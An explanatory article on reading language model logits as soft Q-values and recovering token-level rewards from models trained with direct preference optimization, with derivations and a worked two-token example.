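# Reading Language Model Logits as Soft Q-Values and Token-Level Rewards

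## What are logits, rewards and Q-values?

A large language model is a neural network that scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Many of its methods use Q-values, which estimate how much reward will follow from each available action. A mathematical result shows that, under certain conditions, a language model's scores are soft Q-values, a special kind of Q-value. Under those conditions, anyone who can see the scores can calculate a reward for each token.

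### From scores to probabilities

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the scores with a vocabulary cut down to four words. Given the text "So long and thanks for", the network outputs 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". These raw numbers, called logits, come from the network's last layer, which maps the network's internal representation of the text to one number per token in the vocabulary.

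A logit can be any real number, so it needs converting before it can serve as a probability. The softmax function does this. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(u_a)}{\sum_b \exp(u_b)}$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $u_a$ is the logit of token $a$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the resulting probability. The four logits above give probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

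Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to all four logits leaves them unchanged. This is also why a logit differs from a log-probability. The log-probability of "all" is about −0.81, which is its logit, 1.2, minus 2.01, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials. This subtraction removes the overall level of the logits, and much of what follows depends on whether that level carries any information.

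Software that generates text often divides the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. In the same example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At a temperature of 100, each of the four words has a probability of about 0.25. The software then draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. It stops when it draws a special end token.

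### Writing as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes its problems as Markov decision processes, in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat, which is about the simplest case, as a first example. The state is the room's temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Physics determines how fast the room warms.

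Text generation can be described in the same way. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) formulates it as a token-level decision process. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens generated so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the end of the state to form the new one. The episode finishes at the end token, and the language model is the policy.

Within a single response, the transitions are deterministic. If the policy chooses "all" after "So long and thanks for", the next state is always "So long and thanks for all". The only randomness is in sampling the token. Because the state contains the whole history, no two sequences of tokens lead to the same state, so the possible responses to a prompt form a tree. Transitions are no longer deterministic once a user replies or a search tool returns a page, because this adds text that the policy did not choose.

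A coarser setup, which researchers call the bandit view, counts the whole response as one action. Lambert treats this view as standard for training on human preferences, where each response to a prompt gets one score. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers, oddly, usually learn the reward as if a response were a single action, but then run a learning algorithm that estimates values and makes updates token by token. The token-level process is the relevant one for reading the logits, because a model has logits only for tokens, not for whole responses.

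### Reward, return, value and Q-value

A reward, $r(s,a)$, is the number the agent receives for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. In many problems a discount factor shrinks later rewards, but work on language models usually leaves it out.

The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the return to expect from that state onwards when the agent follows policy $\pi$. The Q-value of an action, as Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, define it, is the return to expect after taking that action in that state and following the policy from then on. Since a token leads to exactly one next state $s'$, the two quantities have a simple relation:

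$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + V^\pi(s'), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

The equation on the left is a form of the Bellman equation. The value after the end token is zero.

Rewards are easy to confuse with Q-values, especially in language models, where most tokens have a reward of zero. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives every token a reward of zero except the end token, which receives the score of the complete response. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The response so far is "The capital is". The model ends up with a correct answer 95% of the time if it continues with "Canberra", and corrects itself 10% of the time if it continues with "Sydney". Both tokens have a reward of zero, but their Q-values are 0.95 and 0.10. If the model picks "Canberra" with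 probability 0.8 and "Sydney" with probability 0.2, the value of the state is 0.78. A token's advantage is its Q-value minus the value of the state, which is 0.17 for "Canberra".

A Q-value includes future rewards, so subtracting the value of the next state from it gives the reward for the current step.

### The entropy term and the KL term

An agent that only maximizes return gains nothing by varying its behaviour, so it can always take the action with the highest Q-value and give every other action a probability of zero. Language models spread their probability over many tokens, so the plain theory describes them badly.

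Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning adds a bonus to the objective in each state. The bonus is $\beta$ times the entropy of the policy, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely, so the bonus favours policies that spread probability more evenly across tokens.

For language models the more common choice is a penalty for moving away from a reference model. This is a frozen copy of some earlier model, usually the one from which reinforcement learning starts. The objective is then

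$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \Big( r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

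The logarithm inside the sum is a token's log ratio, which is its log-probability under the new model minus its log-probability under the reference model. If training doubles a token's probability from 0.15 to 0.30, the log ratio is about 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty for generating that token is about 0.07 units of reward. A token that has become less likely adds slightly to the reward instead, but the average penalty over tokens sampled from the new model is never negative.

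$\beta$ therefore sets the penalty, in units of reward, for departing from the reference model. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the trained model stays to the reference model and the less the reward influences it. Doubling both the reward and $\beta$ leaves the best policy unchanged, so we cannot infer the reward's scale from the policy alone.

Splitting the logarithm of the quotient turns the KL objective into an entropy-regularised one with the reward $r(s,a) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)$, which is the form Rafailov and colleagues use. If the reference model gave every token the same probability, the extra term would be a fixed penalty per token and only the entropy bonus would remain. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) therefore treats the KL version as a generalisation of the entropy version. It also notes that, without discounting, penalising the divergence state by state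 is equivalent to penalising it over whole trajectories. The penalty is therefore the same in the token-level and whole-response views, although they divide up the reward differently.

Developers add the penalty because the learned reward may be unreliable on text from a model that has moved far from its starting point. However, *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) follows several recent projects in dropping the penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero, which saves memory and computation.

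### Where the reward comes in during training

A language model's training begins without any reward. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The loss at each position is the negative log-probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss on instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning terms, both stages are behaviour cloning, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Generalist Reward Models*. The model copies what an expert did in each state without being told what the expert was trying to achieve.

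Reward enters with human preferences. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit an explicit reward model to their choices. This is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

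The left side is the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$, and $R$ is the score. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people made as likely as possible. As with the softmax, only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the predicted choices.

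In the last stage, the language model generates responses to new prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then shifts the language model towards high-scoring responses, usually with the KL penalty in place. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that established this approach, used roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization is an alternative that fits the language model to the comparisons without building a separate reward model.

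Many training recipes now also include reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The reward is correctness, so no reward model is needed. The Chinese company DeepSeek alternated fine-tuning and reinforcement learning over four stages to train its reasoning model R1. For some newer systems, developers first train a set of specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to match them. A finished model's logits therefore reflect a great deal of imitation and, often, several different rewards, which complicates any talk of a single reward behind the model.

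### Working backwards

Reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. For example, someone who sees a heater come on whenever the room drops below 70°F might conclude that the thermostat's target is 70°F. The inference needs an assumption about how behaviour depends on reward, typically that the agent is optimal or close to it. Even then, many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an influential method from 2008, narrows the options by looking for a reward that accounts for the demonstrations while assuming as little as possible about situations they do not cover. Li and colleagues regard fitting a reward model to human comparisons as a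 simplified special case of inverse reinforcement learning.

A language model is in one respect an ideal subject for this kind of inference. Someone watching a thermostat, a driver or a chess player sees only the actions taken, but someone with access to a model's logits can see the exact probability of every action in any state they type in, including actions the model almost never takes.

If training pushes a model towards high reward, it may be possible to recover that reward from the model's logits. This could help an auditor, meaning anyone outside the development team who has to judge whether a model is fit for use. The developer may never have published the training reward. Lambert notes that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of how they trained them. Even a published reward model is hard to inspect, because it is another large neural network that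 returns one number for a whole response without showing how each part contributed. The reward may also be wrong. Lambert calls the signal from human preferences "at best a proxy objective", and one familiar fault is a bias towards long answers. A reward recovered token by token from the model itself might reveal such a fault even if the developer had missed it.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that the logits of any language model are optimal soft Q-values for some reward. But that reward need not be one the model was trained on, and it exists even if the training failed.

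## Why are an optimal policy's logits soft Q-values?

The claim that a language model's logits are soft Q-values comes from an older result about soft-optimal policies, which exactly maximise reward minus the KL penalty. The soft Q-value of a token is the highest total of future rewards minus penalties that the policy can expect after choosing that token. For a soft-optimal policy, the logits equal the soft Q-values divided by $\beta$, apart from a constant that can differ between states. The proof starts at the last token of a response and works backwards.

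### The last token

Suppose the policy has one token left to choose, and let $Q(a)$ be what token $a$ is worth. Splitting the KL penalty as before turns the problem into one with an entropy bonus, so $Q(a)$ is the token's reward plus $\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)$. The policy must pick probabilities $\pi(a)$ that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

To find the best compromise between the two terms, define

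$$V = \beta \log \sum_b \exp\!\big(Q(b)/\beta\big), \qquad \pi^*(a) = \exp\!\big((Q(a)-V)/\beta\big)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is just the softmax of $Q/\beta$, and $V$ is the number that makes its probabilities add up to one. Rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ gives $Q(a) = V + \beta \log \pi^*(a)$. If we put this into the objective, it becomes

$$V - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$V$ does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ and the best achievable score is $V$. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) gives essentially this proof.

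The expression for $V$ is called a log-sum-exp, and it behaves like a softened maximum. For two tokens with Q-values of 2 and 0, $V$ is 2.13 when $\beta$ is 1 and almost exactly 2 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

### Working back to the first token

One step earlier, a token brings any reward due at that step and also leads to a new state $s'$, from which the best achievable score is the $V$ we have just calculated. Its total worth is therefore

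$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s) + V(s')$$

This is the soft Bellman equation. After the end token, $V(s')$ is zero. Rewards from earlier tokens do not appear, because they are the same whichever token comes next.

The policy now faces the same kind of problem as at the last token: it must choose probabilities that maximise the average $Q$ plus an entropy bonus. The same argument gives the same solution:

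$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\beta\big), \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s) = \exp\!\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta\big)$$

Repeating the step back to the prompt gives the soft-optimal policy for the whole response.

A language model's probabilities are the softmax of its logits, and the soft-optimal probabilities are the softmax of $Q/\beta$. Two sets of numbers have the same softmax only if they differ by a constant, so if the model is optimal, each logit equals $Q(s,a)/\beta$ plus a constant for that state. Rafailov and colleagues treat $\beta$ as the sampling temperature, which lets them equate the logits with $Q$ directly. At temperature 1, the logits must first be multiplied by $\beta$. The probabilities do not determine the constant, which is one reason why many different rewards fit the same policy.

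The equations also explain the log ratio between the trained model and the reference model. Substituting the soft Bellman equation into the formula for the policy gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

When we add this up over a response, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This leaves the total reward minus the soft value of the prompt.

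### An example with two tokens

Suppose the vocabulary contains only the tokens A and B, and every response is two tokens long. The reference model gives each token a probability of 0.5 at every step, and $\beta$ is 1. The only reward comes when the response is complete: 2 for AA, 0 for AB, and 1 for BA or BB.

If the first token is A, the soft Q-value of a second A is its reward plus the log of 0.5, or 2 − 0.693 = 1.307, and the soft Q-value of B is −0.693. The soft value of the state is the log-sum-exp of the two, which is 1.434. If the first token is B, both options for the second token have a soft Q-value of 0.307, and the soft value is exactly 1.

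The first token has no immediate reward. A's soft Q-value is −0.693 + 1.434 = 0.741, and B's is −0.693 + 1 = 0.307. The soft value at the start is 1.240. The policy therefore chooses A first with probability exp(0.741 − 1.240), or 0.607. After A, it chooses A again with probability exp(1.307 − 1.434), or 0.881.

We can check the value of 1.434 directly. After A, the policy earns a reward of 2 with probability 0.881, so its expected reward is 1.762. Subtracting the KL penalty of 0.328 for departing from the reference model's even split gives 1.434.

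| Response | Reward | Probability | Log ratio, first token | Log ratio, second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | 0.534 | 0.194 | 0.566 | 0.760 |
| AB | 0 | 0.072 | 0.194 | −1.434 | −1.240 |
| BA | 1 | 0.197 | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 |
| BB | 1 | 0.197 | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 |

In every row, the sum is the reward minus the soft value at the start, which is 1.240. For AA, 0.194 + 0.566 = 2 − 1.240 = 0.760.

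The first A has a positive log ratio even though it earned no reward. Choosing A raised the soft value from 1.240 to 1.434, and the log ratio equals that increase, 0.194, even in AB, which ends up earning nothing. In BA, the second token receives a reward of 1 but has a log ratio of zero, because after B the policy was already certain to earn 1. Reading the log ratios as the original rewards would therefore be wrong for both tokens.

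The soft value after A also depends on $\beta$. With no penalty, an agent would always follow A with A, so the value would be 2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value is 1.931, and the policy opens with A more than 99.9% of the time. With $\beta$ at 10, the value is only 1.050, because the policy stays so close to the reference model that it follows A with B almost half the time. It then opens with A 50.1% of the time.

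### Where the reference model enters

Authors define the soft Q-value in two ways, which can make their formulas look contradictory. Rafailov and colleagues put the reference model's log-probability inside $Q$, and the equations above follow them. Schulman and colleagues leave it outside:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta\big)$$

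Their soft value weights each exponential by the reference probability, so $V$ is the same under both definitions. The policy is also the same, and only the Q-values differ, by $\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)$.

In the example, the first tokens A and B have soft Q-values of 1.434 and 1 if the reference term is outside, and 0.741 and 0.307 if it is inside. The gap between A and B is the same in both cases only because the reference model gives the two tokens equal probability. If the reference model instead opened with A 10% of the time and everything else stayed the same, the outside values would still be 1.434 and 1, but the inside values would be −0.869 for A and 0.895 for B. The soft-optimal policy would then open with A only 14.6% of the time.

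The trained model's logits correspond to the inside version. They would rank B well above A, although A has the better prospects. A token can therefore have a high logit because it leads to reward, or merely because the reference model already favoured it. The log ratio removes the reference model's contribution. Here it is 0.381 for A and −0.053 for B, which correctly ranks A above B.

### Where the result came from

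The idea grew out of an attempt to predict taxi drivers' routes. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected location data from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks and tried to infer what the drivers cared about, such as speed or avoiding sharp turns. Their model gives each route a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The probability of a particular turn then depends on every route that begins with it, and an algorithm can calculate this probability by working backwards from the destination.

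They compare this with a simpler model that applies a softmax to ordinary Q-values. Suppose there are three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. The model of whole routes gives each a probability of one third. The simpler model chooses between two equally good first turns, so it gives 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the others. Soft Q-values correct for this by giving the shared road a higher value, because it leads to two good routes. On 7,403 held-out trips, the most likely route under the whole-route model matched 78.8% of the distance driven, against 77.3% for the simpler model. The gain is small but statistically significant.

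A KL penalty changes the outcome of this example. If the reference policy chooses evenly at each junction, it already takes the lone route half the time. With equal rewards, departing from the reference policy gains nothing, so the split goes back to 50, 25 and 25 percent. The KL penalty favors staying close to the reference policy, whereas the entropy bonus favors an even spread over whole routes.

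The 2008 method handled random outcomes only approximately. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, handled them properly by averaging the soft value over the possible next states. They used the notation $Q^{\mathrm{soft}}$ and $V^{\mathrm{soft}}$, and called the log-sum-exp "softmax", a name that now usually refers to the function that produces probabilities. They also pointed out that replacing the log-sum-exp with a maximum gives value iteration, a standard way of finding the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues cite Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), for the formula for the soft-optimal policy.

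Ziebart's work mostly inferred rewards from behaviour. In 2017, several groups used the same equations to train neural-network agents from rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) introduced an algorithm called soft Q-learning and tested it on simulated swimming and walking robots. They wanted agents to learn all the good ways to do a task, because such agents explore better and are better starting points for learning more specific tasks. They also pointed out that an agent can apply a softmax to its Q-values at each step without being soft-optimal, if those Q-values ignore the entropy available later. A soft-optimal agent also seeks out states that will leave it with several good options.

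*Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) derives the relation between log-probabilities, rewards and changes in value, using an entropy bonus rather than a KL penalty. It proves that the relation holds along any sequence of actions, including ones the policy would almost never choose. The response AB, for example, has a probability of only 7%, but its log ratios still add up to its reward minus the starting value. Conversely, the paper proves that if a policy and a set of values satisfy the relation for every action in every state, the policy is soft-optimal and the values are its soft values.

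The same paper has the closest precedent for reading a language model this way. Reinforcement learning systems often use one network to choose actions and another to estimate values, but Nachum and colleagues showed that a single network can do both. The softmax of its outputs gives the policy, and their log-sum-exp gives the value of the state. The training method compares these values with rewards, so the overall level of the outputs matters. The usual losses for language models, however, depend only on the probabilities, so they leave that level undetermined.

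Schulman and colleagues wanted to explain why Q-learning works even though its estimated Q-values are often very inaccurate. Q-learning adjusts value estimates and derives a policy from them, while policy gradient methods adjust the policy's probabilities directly. Schulman and colleagues proved that, with a KL penalty and under suitable conditions, a soft Q-learning update is a policy gradient update plus a correction to the estimated value of the state. This suggests that an agent can act well even when its value estimates are wrong, as long as the differences between its estimates for different actions are about right.

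Researchers have also derived the same policy in other ways. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) lists several, including treating control as statistical inference and smoothing the maximum in the Bellman equation. Entropy-regularised training also solves certain problems in which the agent must do well even if someone tampers with the rewards.

### How a next-token logit takes account of whole continuations

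*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) derives the soft Bellman equation without starting from reinforcement learning. It starts from an energy-based model, which scores complete responses and gives each one a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. This model doesn't define next-token probabilities, so the paper looks for ones that would give every response the same probability as the energy-based model does.

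An optimal policy's logits are soft Q-values because of the chain rule of probability. The probability that a response begins with A is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that do. In the two-token example, adding the unrounded probabilities of AA and AB gives 0.607, as before. Dividing the probability of AA by this sum gives 0.881, the probability of the second A given the first. The same steps work in general. Taking logarithms then shows that each token's logit is its own reward plus the log-sum-exp over everything that could follow, which is the soft Bellman equation with $\beta = 1$.

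Assignments of rewards to tokens correspond exactly, one to one, with sets of logits. In most reinforcement learning problems an agent can revisit a state, so algorithms typically need a discount factor and many rounds of approximation to find the soft values. Responses of limited length form a tree, so a single backward pass is enough. When there is a reference model, Blondel and colleagues distinguish "total logits", which include the reference model's log-probabilities, from "residual logits", which do not. These are the inside and outside versions of $Q$, respectively.

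Computing rewards from logits takes one log-sum-exp per token, and a computer can do all the tokens of a response in parallel. Computing logits from rewards takes far more computation because it means considering every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ continuations of just ten tokens. This is why developers train a model to approximate the soft-optimal policy, even though they could in principle write it down.

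Blondel and colleagues conclude that next-token predictors can look ahead, because the lowest possible next-token loss equals the lowest possible loss for a model that scores whole responses. If a model fails to plan, they argue, the cause is the difficulty of reaching that minimum and not the objective. They are responding to Bachmann and Nagarajan, who argued in 2024 that next-token training is short-sighted by design and leads to failures of planning.

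The lookahead is a property of the probabilities, and we can infer little from it about how a network produces them. Suppose a training set contained the four responses in the proportions shown in the table. A model could learn to open with A 61% of the time by counting first tokens, without representing any second token. Its logits would still be exact soft Q-values for the rewards in the example.

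The proof also assumes that the model can represent any function. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that the task is harder for a real network, which must score the next token and summarise every possible future from only the text so far. They tested the theory on synthetic language models with vocabularies and responses small enough to calculate everything exactly. A next-token model and a whole-response model reached the same minimum loss, and the formula correctly converted the whole-response model's scores into the next-token model's logits.

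For larger models, if no logit is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the KL divergence between the model and the ideal policy is at most $2T\varepsilon$, where $T$ is the maximum length of a response. With errors of up to 0.01 and responses of up to 500 tokens, the bound is 10. At a divergence of 10, a typical response would be about 22,000 times more likely under one of the two policies than under the other, so the bound guarantees little about long responses, even when the logits are very accurate.

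## How does preference training give each token a reward?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) approximates the soft-optimal policy by fitting the language model itself to people's choices between responses. Anyone with both the fitted model and its reference model can then compute a reward for each token.

### DPO with the whole response as one action

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method in the bandit view. The policy picks a complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$, receives a reward $r(x,y)$ and pays the KL penalty. This is the last-token problem again, with responses in place of tokens, so it has the same kind of solution:

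$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Calculating it would mean scoring every possible response, so nobody can use the formula directly to generate text. But we can take logarithms and solve for the reward instead:

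$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log ratio between the trained model and the reference model. The second term depends on the prompt but not on the response. In the two-token example, $Z$ is 3.456, and its logarithm, 1.240, is the soft value at the start.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts people's choices from the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can supply. DPO adjusts the model $\pi_\theta$ to minimise

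$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the response people preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. In the example, AA has a reward of 2 and AB has a reward of 0, so Bradley–Terry predicts that people will choose AA 88% of the time. The optimal policy's log ratios for the two responses are 0.760 and −1.240. They also differ by exactly 2, so they give the same prediction.

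Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is scaled by a weight that increases as the preferred response's implicit reward falls relative to the rejected one's. The weight is 0.5 if the two rewards are equal, 0.12 if the preferred response leads by two units, and 0.88 if it trails by two. In experiments, removing this weighting can cause the model to degenerate.

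The method worked about as well as reinforcement learning in its first tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. One task was summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm.

*Direct Preference Optimization* proves that writing the reward as a log ratio does not limit which rewards DPO can learn, if equivalent rewards count as the same. Two rewards are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy. Each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one that equals $\beta$ times a log ratio, the one for which $Z(x)$ equals 1. DPO can therefore use that reward to represent the whole class without losing anything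 that comparisons could reveal.

### The same loss, token by token

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the implicit reward splits into one term per token. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) starts from this split to score the risk attached to individual tokens. But the bandit derivation defines a reward only for the whole response, so it does not show whether the term for one token measures anything.

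In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues supply a meaning by deriving the loss again in the token-level decision process. They assume that people compare responses by the sum of their token rewards. The soft Bellman equation gives the Q-value of a token in terms of its reward, and rearranging it gives the reward in terms of the Q-value:

$$r(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) - V(s_{t+1})$$

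For the optimal policy, each Q-value equals $V(s_t) + \beta \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)$. If we substitute this and add up the rewards over a response, the intermediate soft values cancel as before, and only the starting one remains:

$$\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t) = V(s_0) + \sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

$V(s_0)$ takes the place of $\beta \log Z(x)$ and equals it. This term cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, so the DPO loss is unchanged. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the token-level interpretation requires no change to the algorithm, so developers can apply it to models they have already trained with DPO.

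The cancellation requires both responses to start from the same prompt, or their starting values will differ. Both must also be finished, or the soft value at the end will not be zero.

The second condition matters when people compare fragments. In the two-token example, fragments A and B have each earned nothing so far, so they would tie if compared on reward alone. But their log ratios are 0.194 and −0.240. The gap of 0.434 is the difference between the soft values of the states they lead to, 1.434 and 1. Log ratios would therefore predict choices between fragments only if people judged each fragment by its reward so far plus the soft value of the state it leads to.

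Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, prove a version of the result for fragments that adds these soft values. They then cut the longer response in each training pair to the length of the shorter one. Since they cannot calculate the soft values, they keep the original preference labels and assume that the cut rarely changes which response is better. A reward model agreed that the same response was still better in 91% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. Cutting the responses raised the length-adjusted win rate of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 16.9% to 28.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following. For another Llama model, already trained to follow instructions, the length-adjusted win rate rose but the unadjusted rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2%.

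### What Lemma 1 and Theorem 1 prove

*From r to Q* shows in Lemma 1 that, for a fixed reference model and $\beta$, each reward function in the token-level process has exactly one optimal soft Q-function, and each soft Q-function is optimal for exactly one reward function. The derivation can therefore convert rewards to Q-values and back.

The rearranged Bellman equation gives each token's reward from the Q-values. In the other direction, different rewards always give different Q-functions. Suppose two different rewards had the same Q-function. Working backwards from the ends of the responses, we would reach a first token where the rewards differ. All later rewards are the same, so the soft value of the next state is the same too. The token's Q-values must then differ, which contradicts the assumption.

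The argument works because the possible responses form a tree of limited depth. The lemma does not depend on training, so it also holds for a network with random weights, and critics can fairly question how much we can learn from it about a trained one.

Theorem 1 deals with probabilities, which contain less information than Q-values because they do not fix the overall level of the logits. It uses a broader notion of equivalence, under which two rewards are equivalent if they differ by potential-based shaping. This shaping adds $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step, where $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of every response, the additions over a whole response sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every response to a prompt, so people's predicted choices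 between responses also stay the same.

The theorem states that, for any reference model and any positive $\beta$, every such class of rewards consistent with the Bradley–Terry model includes one of the form

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \pi(a \mid s) - \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)$$

provided that the soft value is zero at the end of each response. So a language model trained with DPO can, in principle, become the optimal policy for any reward that assigns a number to every token.

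The two-token example shows what shaping does. Originally, all the reward came with the second token. Suppose we instead pay the reward of 1 for BA and BB as soon as the policy chooses B:

| Token | Original reward | Reward paid earlier | Log ratio in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0 | 0 | 0.194 |
| B first | 0 | 1 | −0.240 |
| A after A | 2 | 2 | 0.566 |
| B after A | 0 | 0 | −1.434 |
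| A after B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B after B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each response's total reward is the same under both schemes, so the optimal policy and its log ratios are also the same. No number of comparisons between finished responses could show which scheme was used.

The theorem concerns what a model can express, but what it learns depends on the data. If a dataset contained every possible response, the total rewards would determine the probability of each response and, by the chain rule, of each token. Real datasets usually have two responses per prompt. Suppose the only comparison for a prompt is that someone preferred AA to BB. The model can fit this by making A more likely as the first token, or by leaving the first token alone and making A more likely after A. Both changes can reduce the loss by the same amount, so which one happens depends on the network and on what it has learned from other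 prompts. Xiao and colleagues similarly object that labels on whole responses don't directly constrain how the model ranks their beginnings.

### A token's log ratio is an advantage

For the optimal policy, each token's log ratio satisfies the equation from the previous section:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

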